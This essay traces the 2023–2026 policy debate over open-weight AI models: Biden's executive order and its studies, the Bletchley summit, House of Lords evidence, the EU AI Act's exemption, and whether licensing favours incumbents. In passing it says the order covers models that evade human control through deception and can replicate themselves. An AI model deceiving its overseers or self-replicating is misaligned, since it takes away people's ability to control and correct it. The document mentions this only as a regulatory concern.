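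In section 4.4, Biden separately gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department was then to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help them. "Publication" most naturally includes posting weights online, so if officials had concluded that a certain kind of model would help an amateur make a virus, they could have recommended a rule against publishing it.

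The second study, run by the Department of Homeland Security, was narrower than NTIA's but in some ways a bigger threat to open models. Its recommendations were due in April, three months before NTIA's. Homeland Security exists to protect the country from attack, whereas NTIA's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes business. The order required Homeland Security to consult experts from AI laboratories, universities and testing organisations, but not the public, so Mozilla or Andreessen Horowitz would have had fewer chances to object. The study was also ordered outside section 4.6, so supporters of open models who read only that section could easily have missed it.

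### Why supporters of openness welcomed the order

Narayanan and colleagues sorted AI policy proposals into six groups to judge what the order meant for openness. They drew on documents including Hawley and Blumenthal's framework and the paper by Seger and colleagues. The only group missing from the order was licensing and liability, which they considered hostile to openness.

They explained that heavy enough liability would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because developers would have to pay for misuse they could not prevent. Requiring developers to watermark everything a model produces would have the same effect, since anyone with the weights could turn the watermark off. The order directed officials to study watermarking and write guidance, but did not require developers to use it.

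The advocates also liked that the order tried to protect what criminals might attack instead of keeping AI away from them. DNA synthesis is the clearest example. Biden told officials to write standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and told agencies that fund biological research to make grantees buy from suppliers that met those standards. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops the buyer whether the advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Screening works without restricting model weights, although the order's conditions applied to federally funded research and so would presumably not cover someone planning an attack.

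The three researchers also had complaints. The order did not require developers to tell the public anything about their training data or how people used their models. It promised a pilot scheme to give academics computing power, but nothing like the large public project to build open models that the researchers wanted. It also contained no exemption for open or non-commercial models. This made no immediate difference, but it would have mattered once open models passed the threshold.

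Narayanan and colleagues correctly observed that the order does not mention existential risk or artificial general intelligence. It does, however, address the worries behind the extinction statement. Its definition covers models that evade human control through deception, and its reporting rules cover whether a model can replicate itself, much as Altman had proposed in May.

All three had a position in the dispute when they judged the order good news on balance for openness. Narayanan signed Mozilla's joint statement, and all three were sceptical of licensing because they thought it would require ever more intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper. But this gave them every reason to object to any restriction they found, so their relief is fairly good evidence that the order contained none.

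President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting system had little time to become the step towards licensing that open-source advocates worried about. His administration has not ruled out its own restrictions. In July 2026, an unnamed senior official left open the possibility of executive action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*.

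### The draft of 23 October

If lobbyists for open models persuaded the White House to order a study instead of a restriction, they must have done it before 30 October 2023. Biden had announced in July that his office was drafting an order, according to Politico's *Biden to push for government standards on AI*, so they had about three months, plus whatever time officials had spent preparing before the announcement.

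Journalists obtained a draft shortly before the signing. On 27 October, Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) described a 111-page draft dated 23 October. The South China Morning Post's *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's story, reported that the draft already required developers of powerful systems to report on their training and testing. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* described a draft with the same date, quoting a sentence about civil rights that appears word for word in the signed order. It also mentioned a computing threshold for models that might be used in cyberattacks.

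None of these reports mentions open weights, so they do not show whether section 4.6 was already in the draft. It probably was, judging by the page count. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) gave the signed order's length as 111 pages, the same as the draft's. At about 180 words a page, section 4.6 would fill roughly a page and a half, so adding it in the last week should have made the order longer unless officials also cut something else or changed the layout. This is weak evidence, however, because officials often cut and add text in the final days.

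The Mozilla statement and the investors' letter came after the order was signed, so they could have influenced only how officials carried it out. If the draft dated 23 October already contained the passage on open weights, two other appeals also came too late to have produced it. Andreessen spoke to senators on 24 October, and LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying on 29 October. That would leave Meta's public statement in July, LeCun's Senate testimony in September, and any private conversations that Meta or others had with the White House as possible influences.

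### Four explanations for the study

Biden may have ordered a study because of lobbying, but he may also have done so because his power as president was limited, his officials disagreed, or too little was known about the risks. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lobbying for open models | An earlier draft with a restriction that later disappeared, or officials describing how advocates changed their minds |
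| Limits on the president's power | Equally light rules for closed models, and officials saying that stronger ones were a matter for Congress |
| Disagreement among officials | Officials making both cases, and different departments receiving different parts of the problem |
| Lack of evidence | Officials asking for measurements and saying they could not yet judge the risk |

More than one of these explanations could be true. An official unsure of the evidence might have listened more carefully to lobbyists, and a lawyer's doubts could have ended an argument that neither side was winning.

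### What a president could order

A president cannot create a licensing system by decree. Congress would normally have to pass a law to set up the regulator, let it refuse licences and set penalties. This explains the absence of licensing better than lobbying for open models does. If Meta had defeated a plan to license powerful models, some of it might have survived for closed ones, but their developers did not need licences either, even though Altman had asked for a licensing regime, as Heath noted.

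Buchanan's later remarks fit this account. In June 2024, he told the Washington AI Network that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". Asked whether companies should have to publish information about their training data, he said that the government had no authority to compel it, and that how much it could compel was ultimately up to Congress. He thought the administration was making full use of its existing powers. At an event that December, he said the government had "very little control over what companies put out", according to the transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

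But at the same event he described the order as part of a deliberate "light touch", which suggests that officials would not have wanted much stronger rules even with more power. He was speaking after Trump had won the election and promised to revoke the order, so he had a reason to make it sound moderate.

Free-speech law might also have been an obstacle to a ban on publishing weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the export of encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, unlike the 70 billion numbers in Llama 2, which nobody writes or reads. A developer could still have sued over a ban, and the government might have lost. However, the officials do not give this as a reason for section 4.6 in any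 of their accounts. The order's list of principles mentions First Amendment rights, but in connection with the misuse of personal data.

Limits on Biden's legal power explain why he didn't impose a licence or a ban, but they do not fully explain why he asked an open question about weights when he could have asked for a rule. He used emergency powers to have the Commerce Department propose rules for cloud companies, and he could have asked it to look for similar powers over weights. Hawley and Blumenthal had suggested export controls on advanced models, and the administration had already used such controls to restrict chip sales to China. The courts might have rejected such an attempt, but Biden could have asked for a proposal without first winning a case.

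### What officials thought about open models

On the day of the signing, Casey Newton of Platformer asked Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether the government had taken a side between open and closed models. It had not, and officials were still working on the issue. She praised open source as an "engine of innovation and business" but called its ability to spread the technology "phenomenal", which she did not mean entirely as a compliment. Prabhakar, who had worked in venture capital and run the Pentagon research agency DARPA, said she would have called the technology "democratizing" as an investor and "proliferating" at the Defense Department.

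This is the best evidence of the administration's thinking, because Prabhakar gave it before anyone knew the study's outcome. She also attended the White House meetings on AI, scheduled for three times a week, that Bruce Reed chaired. Reed, a deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. According to Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, the other regular attendees included the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the director of the National Economic Council, Lael Brainard.

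The profile describes a split like the one in Prabhakar's answer. Security officials worried that military uses of AI would spread from China and Russia to smaller countries and terrorists, while economic officials feared that governments would overregulate American companies. The profile does not report any argument about open weights, though the two groups could have disagreed about them and settled on a study. Giving one study to Homeland Security and the other to Commerce would fit that explanation, but it could just reflect what the departments normally do.

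In the profile, Reed spoke at length about AI without mentioning open models. He lay awake worrying about voice cloning, and said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about homemade biological weapons. Open weights can make these dangers worse, as Hawley and Blumenthal had complained to Meta. Reed also said that every company had to take responsibility for whether its products were safe. That is harder for a developer that publishes weights than for one that runs its own service. Nothing in his remarks suggests that he was determined to protect open models.

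### Davidson and the missing evidence

Alan Davidson, who received the assignment as head of NTIA, discussed it in December 2023 in Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023). He called it "a pretty clear homework assignment" and said his agency was not trying to prejudge the answer. He was glad that "no one jumped to one conclusion or the other", which he thought would have been easy to do. He expected to find middle options, such as different rules for different levels of risk, or safeguards that users could not easily remove from an open model.

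Davidson was more concerned with present harms, such as bias and threats to security, than with human extinction, and he thought dealing with the former could help prevent the latter. If his priorities were typical, extinction was not the main concern of the people handling the question, and Meta's efforts to rebut arguments about it may have made little difference.

NTIA began its consultation that month with an event in Washington at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, had signed the Mozilla statement six weeks earlier. Advocates of openness clearly had access to officials by then, but that is weak evidence that they had it before the order.

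Officials had little evidence to work from in 2023. According to Politico's profile, members at a cabinet meeting that summer tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. This didn't show what an open model might do, because ChatGPT's safeguards would have stopped it from helping even if it had been capable of it.

In July 2024, NTIA reported that it saw no need for restrictions at that point, according to Fortune (2024). Davidson attributed this to the shortage of evidence. He told Axios, in *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), that nobody could yet measure very precisely how much risk open systems added, so the agency had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". He was explaining NTIA's decision after nine months of work, not the drafting of section 4.6, although the questions in that section suggest that its drafters may have had the same difficulty.

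A lack of evidence can support policies other than a study. Seger and colleagues had used the same uncertainty to argue that developers should withhold highly capable models until they knew more. Officials instead ordered a study and left developers free to publish, which in effect put the burden of proof on the people who wanted restrictions. That probably seemed a small risk to take for nine months, since no open model was near the threshold.

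### RAND and the reporting rules

The best-documented outside involvement in the executive order came from people worried about catastrophic risks. In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US government for decades, had helped draft the order (summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*, 2023). That year, RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a threat to human survival.

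Citing an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, Politico linked RAND chief executive Jason Matheny, senior information scientist Jeff Alstott and other staff to the order's reporting requirements and other provisions, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. Matheny had earlier worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House.

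In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND had apparently played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4 (Cruz 2024). RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz's letter, it had replied to the earlier story that it supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

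All the accounts agree that RAND contributed something to the order, and they differ less than they seem to on whether it helped draft the order or only gave advice. That distinction can depend on whether officials use an organisation's recommended paragraph or rewrite it. Cruz thought the order protected established AI companies, and Horowitz had told Axios something similar, but RAND's part in the reporting rules does not show that those companies wrote them.

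Open Philanthropy's influence extended beyond RAND. Another Politico story, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* distinguished between having links to a funder and taking its instructions when it discussed Buchanan and Matheny, who both had ties to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, while in government.

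RAND's involvement matters because section 4 contains both the reporting rules and the passage on open weights. People who feared catastrophe contributed to the section, yet it did not restrict the publication of weights. Perhaps they asked for a restriction and other officials refused. They may equally have thought that reports and studies were the right first step. "Frontier AI Regulation", published in July, largely took that view of the models of that year. The reporting on RAND supports neither explanation, because it does not connect RAND with section 4.6.

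### Lobbying for open models before the signing

Meta had contact with the administration before October. It joined the voluntary safety commitments that the White House announced in July, and Buchanan described the order as building on them. But companies that make closed models had contact earlier. In May 2023, the White House invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to a meeting and asked them to return in a month with ideas for rules. Politico's profile does not list Meta among them. After the signing, Newton concluded that the government was regulating the AI industry "largely on its own terms", and gave Altman and Amodei credit for asking for regulation early.

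Meta was also poorly placed to persuade this White House. Reed had spent years criticising social media companies and had not let his children use Facebook when they were young. He kept a mug on his desk with the names of Tim Wu, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, three well-known opponents of monopoly who all joined the administration. He would have known without LeCun's warning that a few companies might gain too much control over AI. The order tells agencies to promote competition and help small developers, which had concerned the administration since its first months, long before LLaMA was leaked.

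Section 4.6 includes one of the advocates' favourite arguments, that open weights help safety research. This may not reflect Meta's influence, because Seger and colleagues had also accepted the benefits for research, as had Hawley and Blumenthal in their complaint to Meta. Officials could have taken the point from either side. The order has no exemption for open models, though European negotiators were discussing one at the time. A successful lobbying campaign would more likely have produced such an exemption.

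In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called pressure from companies with a stake in the outcome an undeniable part of how the government makes decisions. He was mainly discussing the controls on exporting chips to China, which the administration imposed although the chipmaker Nvidia opposed them. He thought officials had mostly decided that case on the facts. The White House could therefore resist a rich company when its officials were convinced of a danger, but they were not convinced about open weights, and undecided officials are easier to influence.

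None of these accounts describes a restriction on open weights that officials drafted and then dropped. The claim that open-source advocates brought about the study therefore rests on the order of events and on the fact that they liked the result. Meta and its allies may have helped to make the benefits of openness familiar in Washington, which would have made a neutral study easier to choose. But Biden's limited powers, his officials' mixed feelings and the lack of evidence would probably have led to section 4.6 without them. That judgement could change if a draft from August or September contained a ban on publishing weights or a permit requirement, because someone must then have had it removed before the order was issued in October, and Meta would be an obvious candidate.

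## The same appeals in Britain and the European Union

President Biden had no AI bill to sign when he ordered a study of open weights. Britain had no AI bill in autumn 2023 either, but it was about to host the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. The European Union was in the last weeks of negotiating a law, the AI Act, so its negotiators had to specify in the text what developers of open models must do.

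### Open models at the Bletchley summit

Supporters of open models were well represented at the summit on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Mozilla Foundation and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models. LeCun and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, made the company's case for optimism about AI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The Center for AI Safety and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also attended.

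On the first day, participants divided into eight groups, whose discussions the government summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on unpredictable advances in AI dealt most directly with open models, accepting that they help research and transparency but noting that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. Its chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open systems such as Linux. He wondered whether the same practice could continue for large AI models, as ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported. Mozilla's supporters had seen the same history as a reason to keep AI models open.

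The scientists' group wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and warned against the kind of concentrated power that had developed on the internet. A group on national policy had licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but neither appears in the published summary of its discussion.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, told reporters that governments also disagreed significantly about open source, according to the news story *Countries at UK summit pledge to tackle* (2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers the debate in one sentence, which notes possible risks to safety and possible benefits for innovation and transparency. It also records a suggestion that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them. Such a requirement would have come close to licensing, but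 participants agreed only to return to it at later summits.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the summit's first day, doesn't mention open source, open models or weights. The signatories gave developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, whether or not they publish their models, and favoured proportionate, "pro-innovation" regulation. They warned of catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction. Meta could accept all of this without changing how it released Llama, and a government that wanted to restrict open models later could accept it too.

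British ministers were friendlier to open source than the summit's agenda suggested. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", partly because he wanted AI to reach developing countries (Wodecki, 2023, *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*). Although Sunak worried about the gravest dangers of AI, he made much the same commitment, as Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess* reported.

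### Evidence to the House of Lords

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee investigated large language models that autumn. On 8 November, Baroness Harding asked witnesses whether the arguments on both sides were simply commercial self-interest. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day is especially useful because members put the advocates' claims to people who build and test AI systems.

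Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai repeated the argument of the joint statement he had signed, that more people examining a model would find and fix more of its problems. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, offered open-source facial recognition software as a counterexample. Academics had publicly reported race, gender and age biases in it, but nobody had fixed the models, and people were still using them. He was describing how a client might argue for closed software, and said the right choice depended on the application.

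John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, doubted that regulators needed access to a model's weights. He expected to learn nothing from looking at two billion numbers, and would rather know what data the developer had used and whether it suited the task. A closed company could also disclose that information.

Draief was more convincing about the cost of safety tests. He supported testing before release, but warned that only a few companies could afford an onerous process. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also considered risk assessments before release necessary. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz in its written evidence to the same inquiry, neither asked the committee to leave open models unregulated.

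Meta's Rob Sherman appeared six days later, alongside Owen Larter of Microsoft. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 14 November, Sherman argued that open models let small firms use technology they could not afford to build. He admitted Meta's reasons were "not only altruistic", since the company benefited from other people's improvements. He also said Meta was "not dogmatic" and had sometimes decided against open release. Larter supported open source in general but wanted companies to think carefully before publishing the next generation of powerful models. The two companies were closer on this point than LeCun's posts about a ban on open research would suggest.

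A committee member reminded the Microsoft and Meta witnesses that Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, had earlier testified that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". The chair, Baroness Stowell, then asked whether the companies could recall a model found to be unsafe. Sherman said it depended on the technology. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* described both men as dodging the question. Meta could not recall the weights of Llama 2, which thousands of people had already downloaded.

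### What the Lords concluded

The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its members largely agreed with LeCun about extinction. They called the concerns exaggerated and thought such a threat was almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

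The committee nevertheless found a "credible security risk" from the spread of highly capable open models, which criminals might misuse and nobody could recall. It cited the paper by Seger and colleagues on this point. It thought banning open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to look for ways to track models after release, and to review how far developers could safely publish the weights of some types of model. The proposed work resembled the study Biden had ordered from NTIA, but the committee could only recommend it. The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

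The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, had taken a similar view of the timing. He told the committee that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could stay at their current level, but he was worried about the next generation.

The advocates did better on market power. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended this for market competition but left out open innovation, and added that this did not mean backing open models over closed ones. It asked only that regulation not stifle "low-risk" open developers. This is a rare case in which a specific request from an open-model company can be traced to an official recommendation.

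They also judged the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Their explanation was broader than LeCun's. Companies might lobby for rules that suited them, and officials who knew little about AI might rely on a narrow group of experts and absorb their assumptions. The members noted that Meta and IBM had their own alliance, as OpenAI and Google did, and that each side wanted rules that helped it. They recommended measuring how new policies affected competition, having outsiders challenge draft policies, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation.

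The government's response disappointed them. In May 2024 Stowell wrote to the technology secretary asking for more action on competition and copyright, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. When the Lords debated the report that November, she was still urging ministers to avoid policies that would limit open-source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. By then Labour had replaced Sunak's government, which had left office without legislating on powerful models.

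### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament also wanted duties for developers of foundation models. Its June 2023 text required them to assess and reduce risks, even if they released their models under open-source licences. By October, negotiators were moving towards light rules for most foundation models and stricter rules for the most powerful.

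In the second week of November, French, German and Italian officials opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card, a short document describing the model's capabilities, limits and testing, and would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks came from applications of AI and not from the technology itself, a distinction LeCun and Ng were making at the same time. But their plan treated open and closed models alike, so it would have relieved OpenAI and Google of binding duties just as much as Mistral.

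Mistral was only about half a year old. It had raised €105 million in June, before it had a product, and was France's best hope of a home-grown rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, the French digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In June 2023 he, LeCun and more than 150 others, mostly European executives, signed an open letter saying that Parliament's version of the law would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

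In September the French government appointed O, LeCun and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a new committee advising it on generative AI. Nothing comparable is known to have happened in Washington, where the advocates' access to the government before the executive order is mostly guesswork. France's serving digital minister also signed Mozilla's joint statement, less than two weeks before the talks stalled.

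In November, Mensch publicly set out Mistral's position that the law should regulate products, and compared foundation models to programming languages. He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though someone might write malware in it. The comparison leaves out his opponents' worry that a capable enough model might write the malware for a criminal who can't program and so could do little with C. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, said Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest.

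Germany had its own national contender, Aleph Alpha, which announced a funding round of more than $500 million that November from investors including the German companies Bosch and SAP. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so a wish to protect a national champion cannot fully explain its position. O's access also does not prove that he changed French policy. President Macron's government had wanted a French AI industry before Mistral existed, and might have opposed the rules without his prompting.

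### Open models in the AI Act

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The three governments did not get their main demand, because the Act imposes binding duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for roughly what others call foundation models. Developers can still use codes to show that they comply. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

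Open models received an exemption, in Article 53, from some of the duties.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
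| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use to research or require large companies to get separate permission. Llama 2 would therefore not have qualified, because its licence required separate permission for companies with more than 700 million users. The Open Source Initiative had objected in 2023 to Meta calling the model open source, and the guidelines gave that dispute over terminology legal consequences.

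The exemption also ends where a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Training Llama 2 took about a twelfth of that. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one, so the model fell within Europe's strictest tier while Meta had nothing to report under Biden's order.

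Even in that tier, the Act does not ban publication or require a licence. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. Under the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, the developer no longer has to guard the weights against theft once it publishes them. But if testing showed that a model could help someone cause a disaster, and no safeguard would survive publication, a developer that published the weights would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk.

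The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Mistral signed the code of practice. Meta refused, calling the code legally uncertain and an overreach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, comply.

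### Appeals and national interest

In the European Union, the advocates won an explicit exemption, which they did not get from Biden or Sunak, but the law containing it is also stricter towards the largest open models than the American or British measures. This is partly because the governments were at different stages. Biden could postpone the question, and the countries at Bletchley could leave it out of their declaration, but European negotiators had to finish a law that Parliament had already proposed should cover open models.

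The appeals were similar everywhere, and two of the governments that acted on them most forcefully had a company to protect. Britain's interests were less clear because Google DeepMind, which keeps its best models closed, and Stability AI, which publishes its models, are both based in London. The Lords concluded that the country would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed models. The United States also had companies of both kinds, Meta and OpenAI. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of industrial interest from other causes, but France's position is hard to explain without it.

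Mistral's next step also suggests that France had not mainly been defending openness. On 26 February 2024, about three weeks after the member states approved the final text, Mistral released its most powerful model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day, and Microsoft invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American technology companies.

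The arguments for openness affected the details of the law. The Act's preamble treats published weights and documentation as a form of transparency, and so as a reason to excuse open developers from some paperwork. It also warns that the rules may be harder to enforce on the most powerful models after an open release, as Seger and colleagues had argued. Mistral may have got a hearing because of national interest, but it got no exemption for models above the threshold.

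## Does licensing protect incumbents?

In Washington, London and Brussels, advocates of open models warned that strict rules would leave AI to the companies already leading it. Some added that those companies wanted licences for this reason, and so their talk of extinction was insincere. These claims need different evidence. An economist could work out whether licences favour large companies without knowing what anyone at OpenAI wanted. Showing that a company sought licences to keep out rivals would take internal documents, or lobbying that no other motive explains. Showing that its chief executive did not believe a warning about extinction would take evidence of what he thought.

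### The cost of a licence

Much of the cost of complying with a licence doesn't depend on the developer's size. A company with 50 staff and one with 50,000 both need someone who can test how accurately a model answers questions about biological weapons. Suppose that testing, security, lawyers and paperwork cost every licensed developer $10 million a year. This figure and those below are illustrative, not estimates for any real scheme.

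| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Cost of compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share of budget | 0.1% | 25% |
| Paying customers | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Cost per customer | 10 cents | $100 |

The large developer could easily afford the licence, but the small one would have to find more investors, charge much higher prices, or give up. If it gave up, some of its customers would go to the large developer, which might then profit from the rule by earning more from them than it had spent on its licence.

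A licence also takes time to get, and the regulator can refuse it. A large company can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

The calculation changes if small developers do not need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any training run that cost less than roughly $100 million. The small developer in the example could not afford a bigger run, so it would pay nothing for licensing. For a developer that could, the licence would add at most 10% to the cost of the run. Mistral's first €105 million would have paid for about one run at the threshold and little else. At 2023 prices, a high threshold would have exempted nearly all small firms.

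The threshold might not have spared small companies for long. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million after four years, and the $10 million licence would add 40%. The regulator could raise the threshold to keep exempting them, but it would then also exempt models as powerful as those it had once thought dangerous enough to license. Narayanan and colleagues expected developers to respond to burdensome rules by keeping their models just below the threshold. Only companies willing to put up with the rules would then build the largest models.

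### Open companies and closed companies

No developer, whether Meta or a student, can meet a duty to control how people use a model after publishing its weights. A start-up with a closed model could comply, and might win customers from its open rivals. Such a duty therefore protects closed companies from open ones, whatever their size. A threshold based on computing power would not help an open developer above it.

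Exempting open models from the duty might make things worse for small businesses. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat made this argument in a reply to European campaigners for open source, which *Open (For Business)* discusses (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023). Suppose a ten-person company fine-tunes a Llama model for use in hospitals. If Meta has no duties because it published the weights, the company may have to document and test a model it did not build and knows much less about than Meta does. LeCun and Ng's plan to regulate only applications has the same weakness.

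### Computing power and data

David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute published their paper in August 2023, before most of the autumn's appeals. Like Seger and colleagues, they doubted that open models would do much to spread power over AI. Publishing a finished model's weights doesn't give people the means to build the next one.

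Computing power is the main obstacle. Only a few companies own enough of it to train a leading model, and most developers train on Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software. Running a popular model is expensive too. Widder and colleagues cited a rough estimate that ChatGPT used more computing power every week than OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4. A start-up that gets its weights free from Meta will probably still rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft once it has many users.

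Data are easier to get but not ready to use. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but a developer then has to filter it and combine it with other sources. The makers of BLOOM, an open model trained on a French public supercomputer, combined 498 datasets. Developers also pay many people to label examples and judge a model's answers.

Most open projects fine-tune a model that a large company has already trained. Widder and colleagues called the resulting products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They compared this with Google's Android, whose openness encouraged competition among apps but did not make it easier to develop a rival operating system. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2022 that Google and Apple effectively had a duopoly.

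Kapoor and Narayanan warned that licensing would leave everyone relying on similar models, and Widder and colleagues answered that this was already happening. Widder and colleagues were right that a few companies could take control without a ban on open models, but this doesn't show that licensing would be harmless. Licensing might still drive out some of the few competitors that remain.

Later events also support a more favorable view of open models than the paper's. By 2025, successful Chinese open models had given American companies new competition, though mostly from developers with the money to train large models themselves.

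Some opponents of monopoly worried about large technology companies, but licensing was not their main concern. On 4 December 2023, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups wrote to Lael Brainard at the White House about the executive order. They complained that the high cost of AI infrastructure already gave large companies "a built-in advantage". They also objected to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and to Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, and cited a count of 73 AI start-ups that Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had bought by May 2023. They wanted public investment in infrastructure, support for open-source software, and perhaps rules to break up companies or make them treat rivals fairly, none of which would be achieved by dropping a plan for licences.

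### What the companies wanted in 2023

In May 2023, Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, but that month OpenAI also opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for existing models and wanted strict oversight only for much more capable ones. Widder and colleagues saw this as an attempt by OpenAI to use regulation to protect itself from competitors, because it would exempt GPT-4 while restricting any model that might overtake it.

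It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI supported licensing to hold back its rivals, but its proposed exemption also covered open-source projects. OpenAI was also among the companies most likely to build a model far more capable than GPT-4, and if it did, it would have been one of the first to need a licence. Its position is consistent with either a sincere fear of future models or a wish to limit competition.

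A leaked memo by a Google engineer is better evidence that people at a leading company saw open models as a commercial threat. The engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, and that Meta was the clear winner from the LLaMA leak because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". But in the passages that Widder and colleagues quote, the engineer discusses the value of owning the system that other developers build on, as Google does with Android, and does not suggest asking the government to require licences. The memo also doesn't establish that Google as a company held these views.

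In Europe, Google lobbied in favour of open source, telling officials that the AI Act would have "a chilling effect on open collaboration". The chief executive of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also wanted open-source developers left out of the Act. Widder and colleagues attributed this to self-interest as well. Microsoft gained from open code through GitHub and from closed models through OpenAI, so it could benefit whichever side won. They may be right, but if self-interest can explain lobbying both for and against rules on open models, it is weak evidence for LeCun's accusation that Google DeepMind's chief executive was lobbying to ban them.

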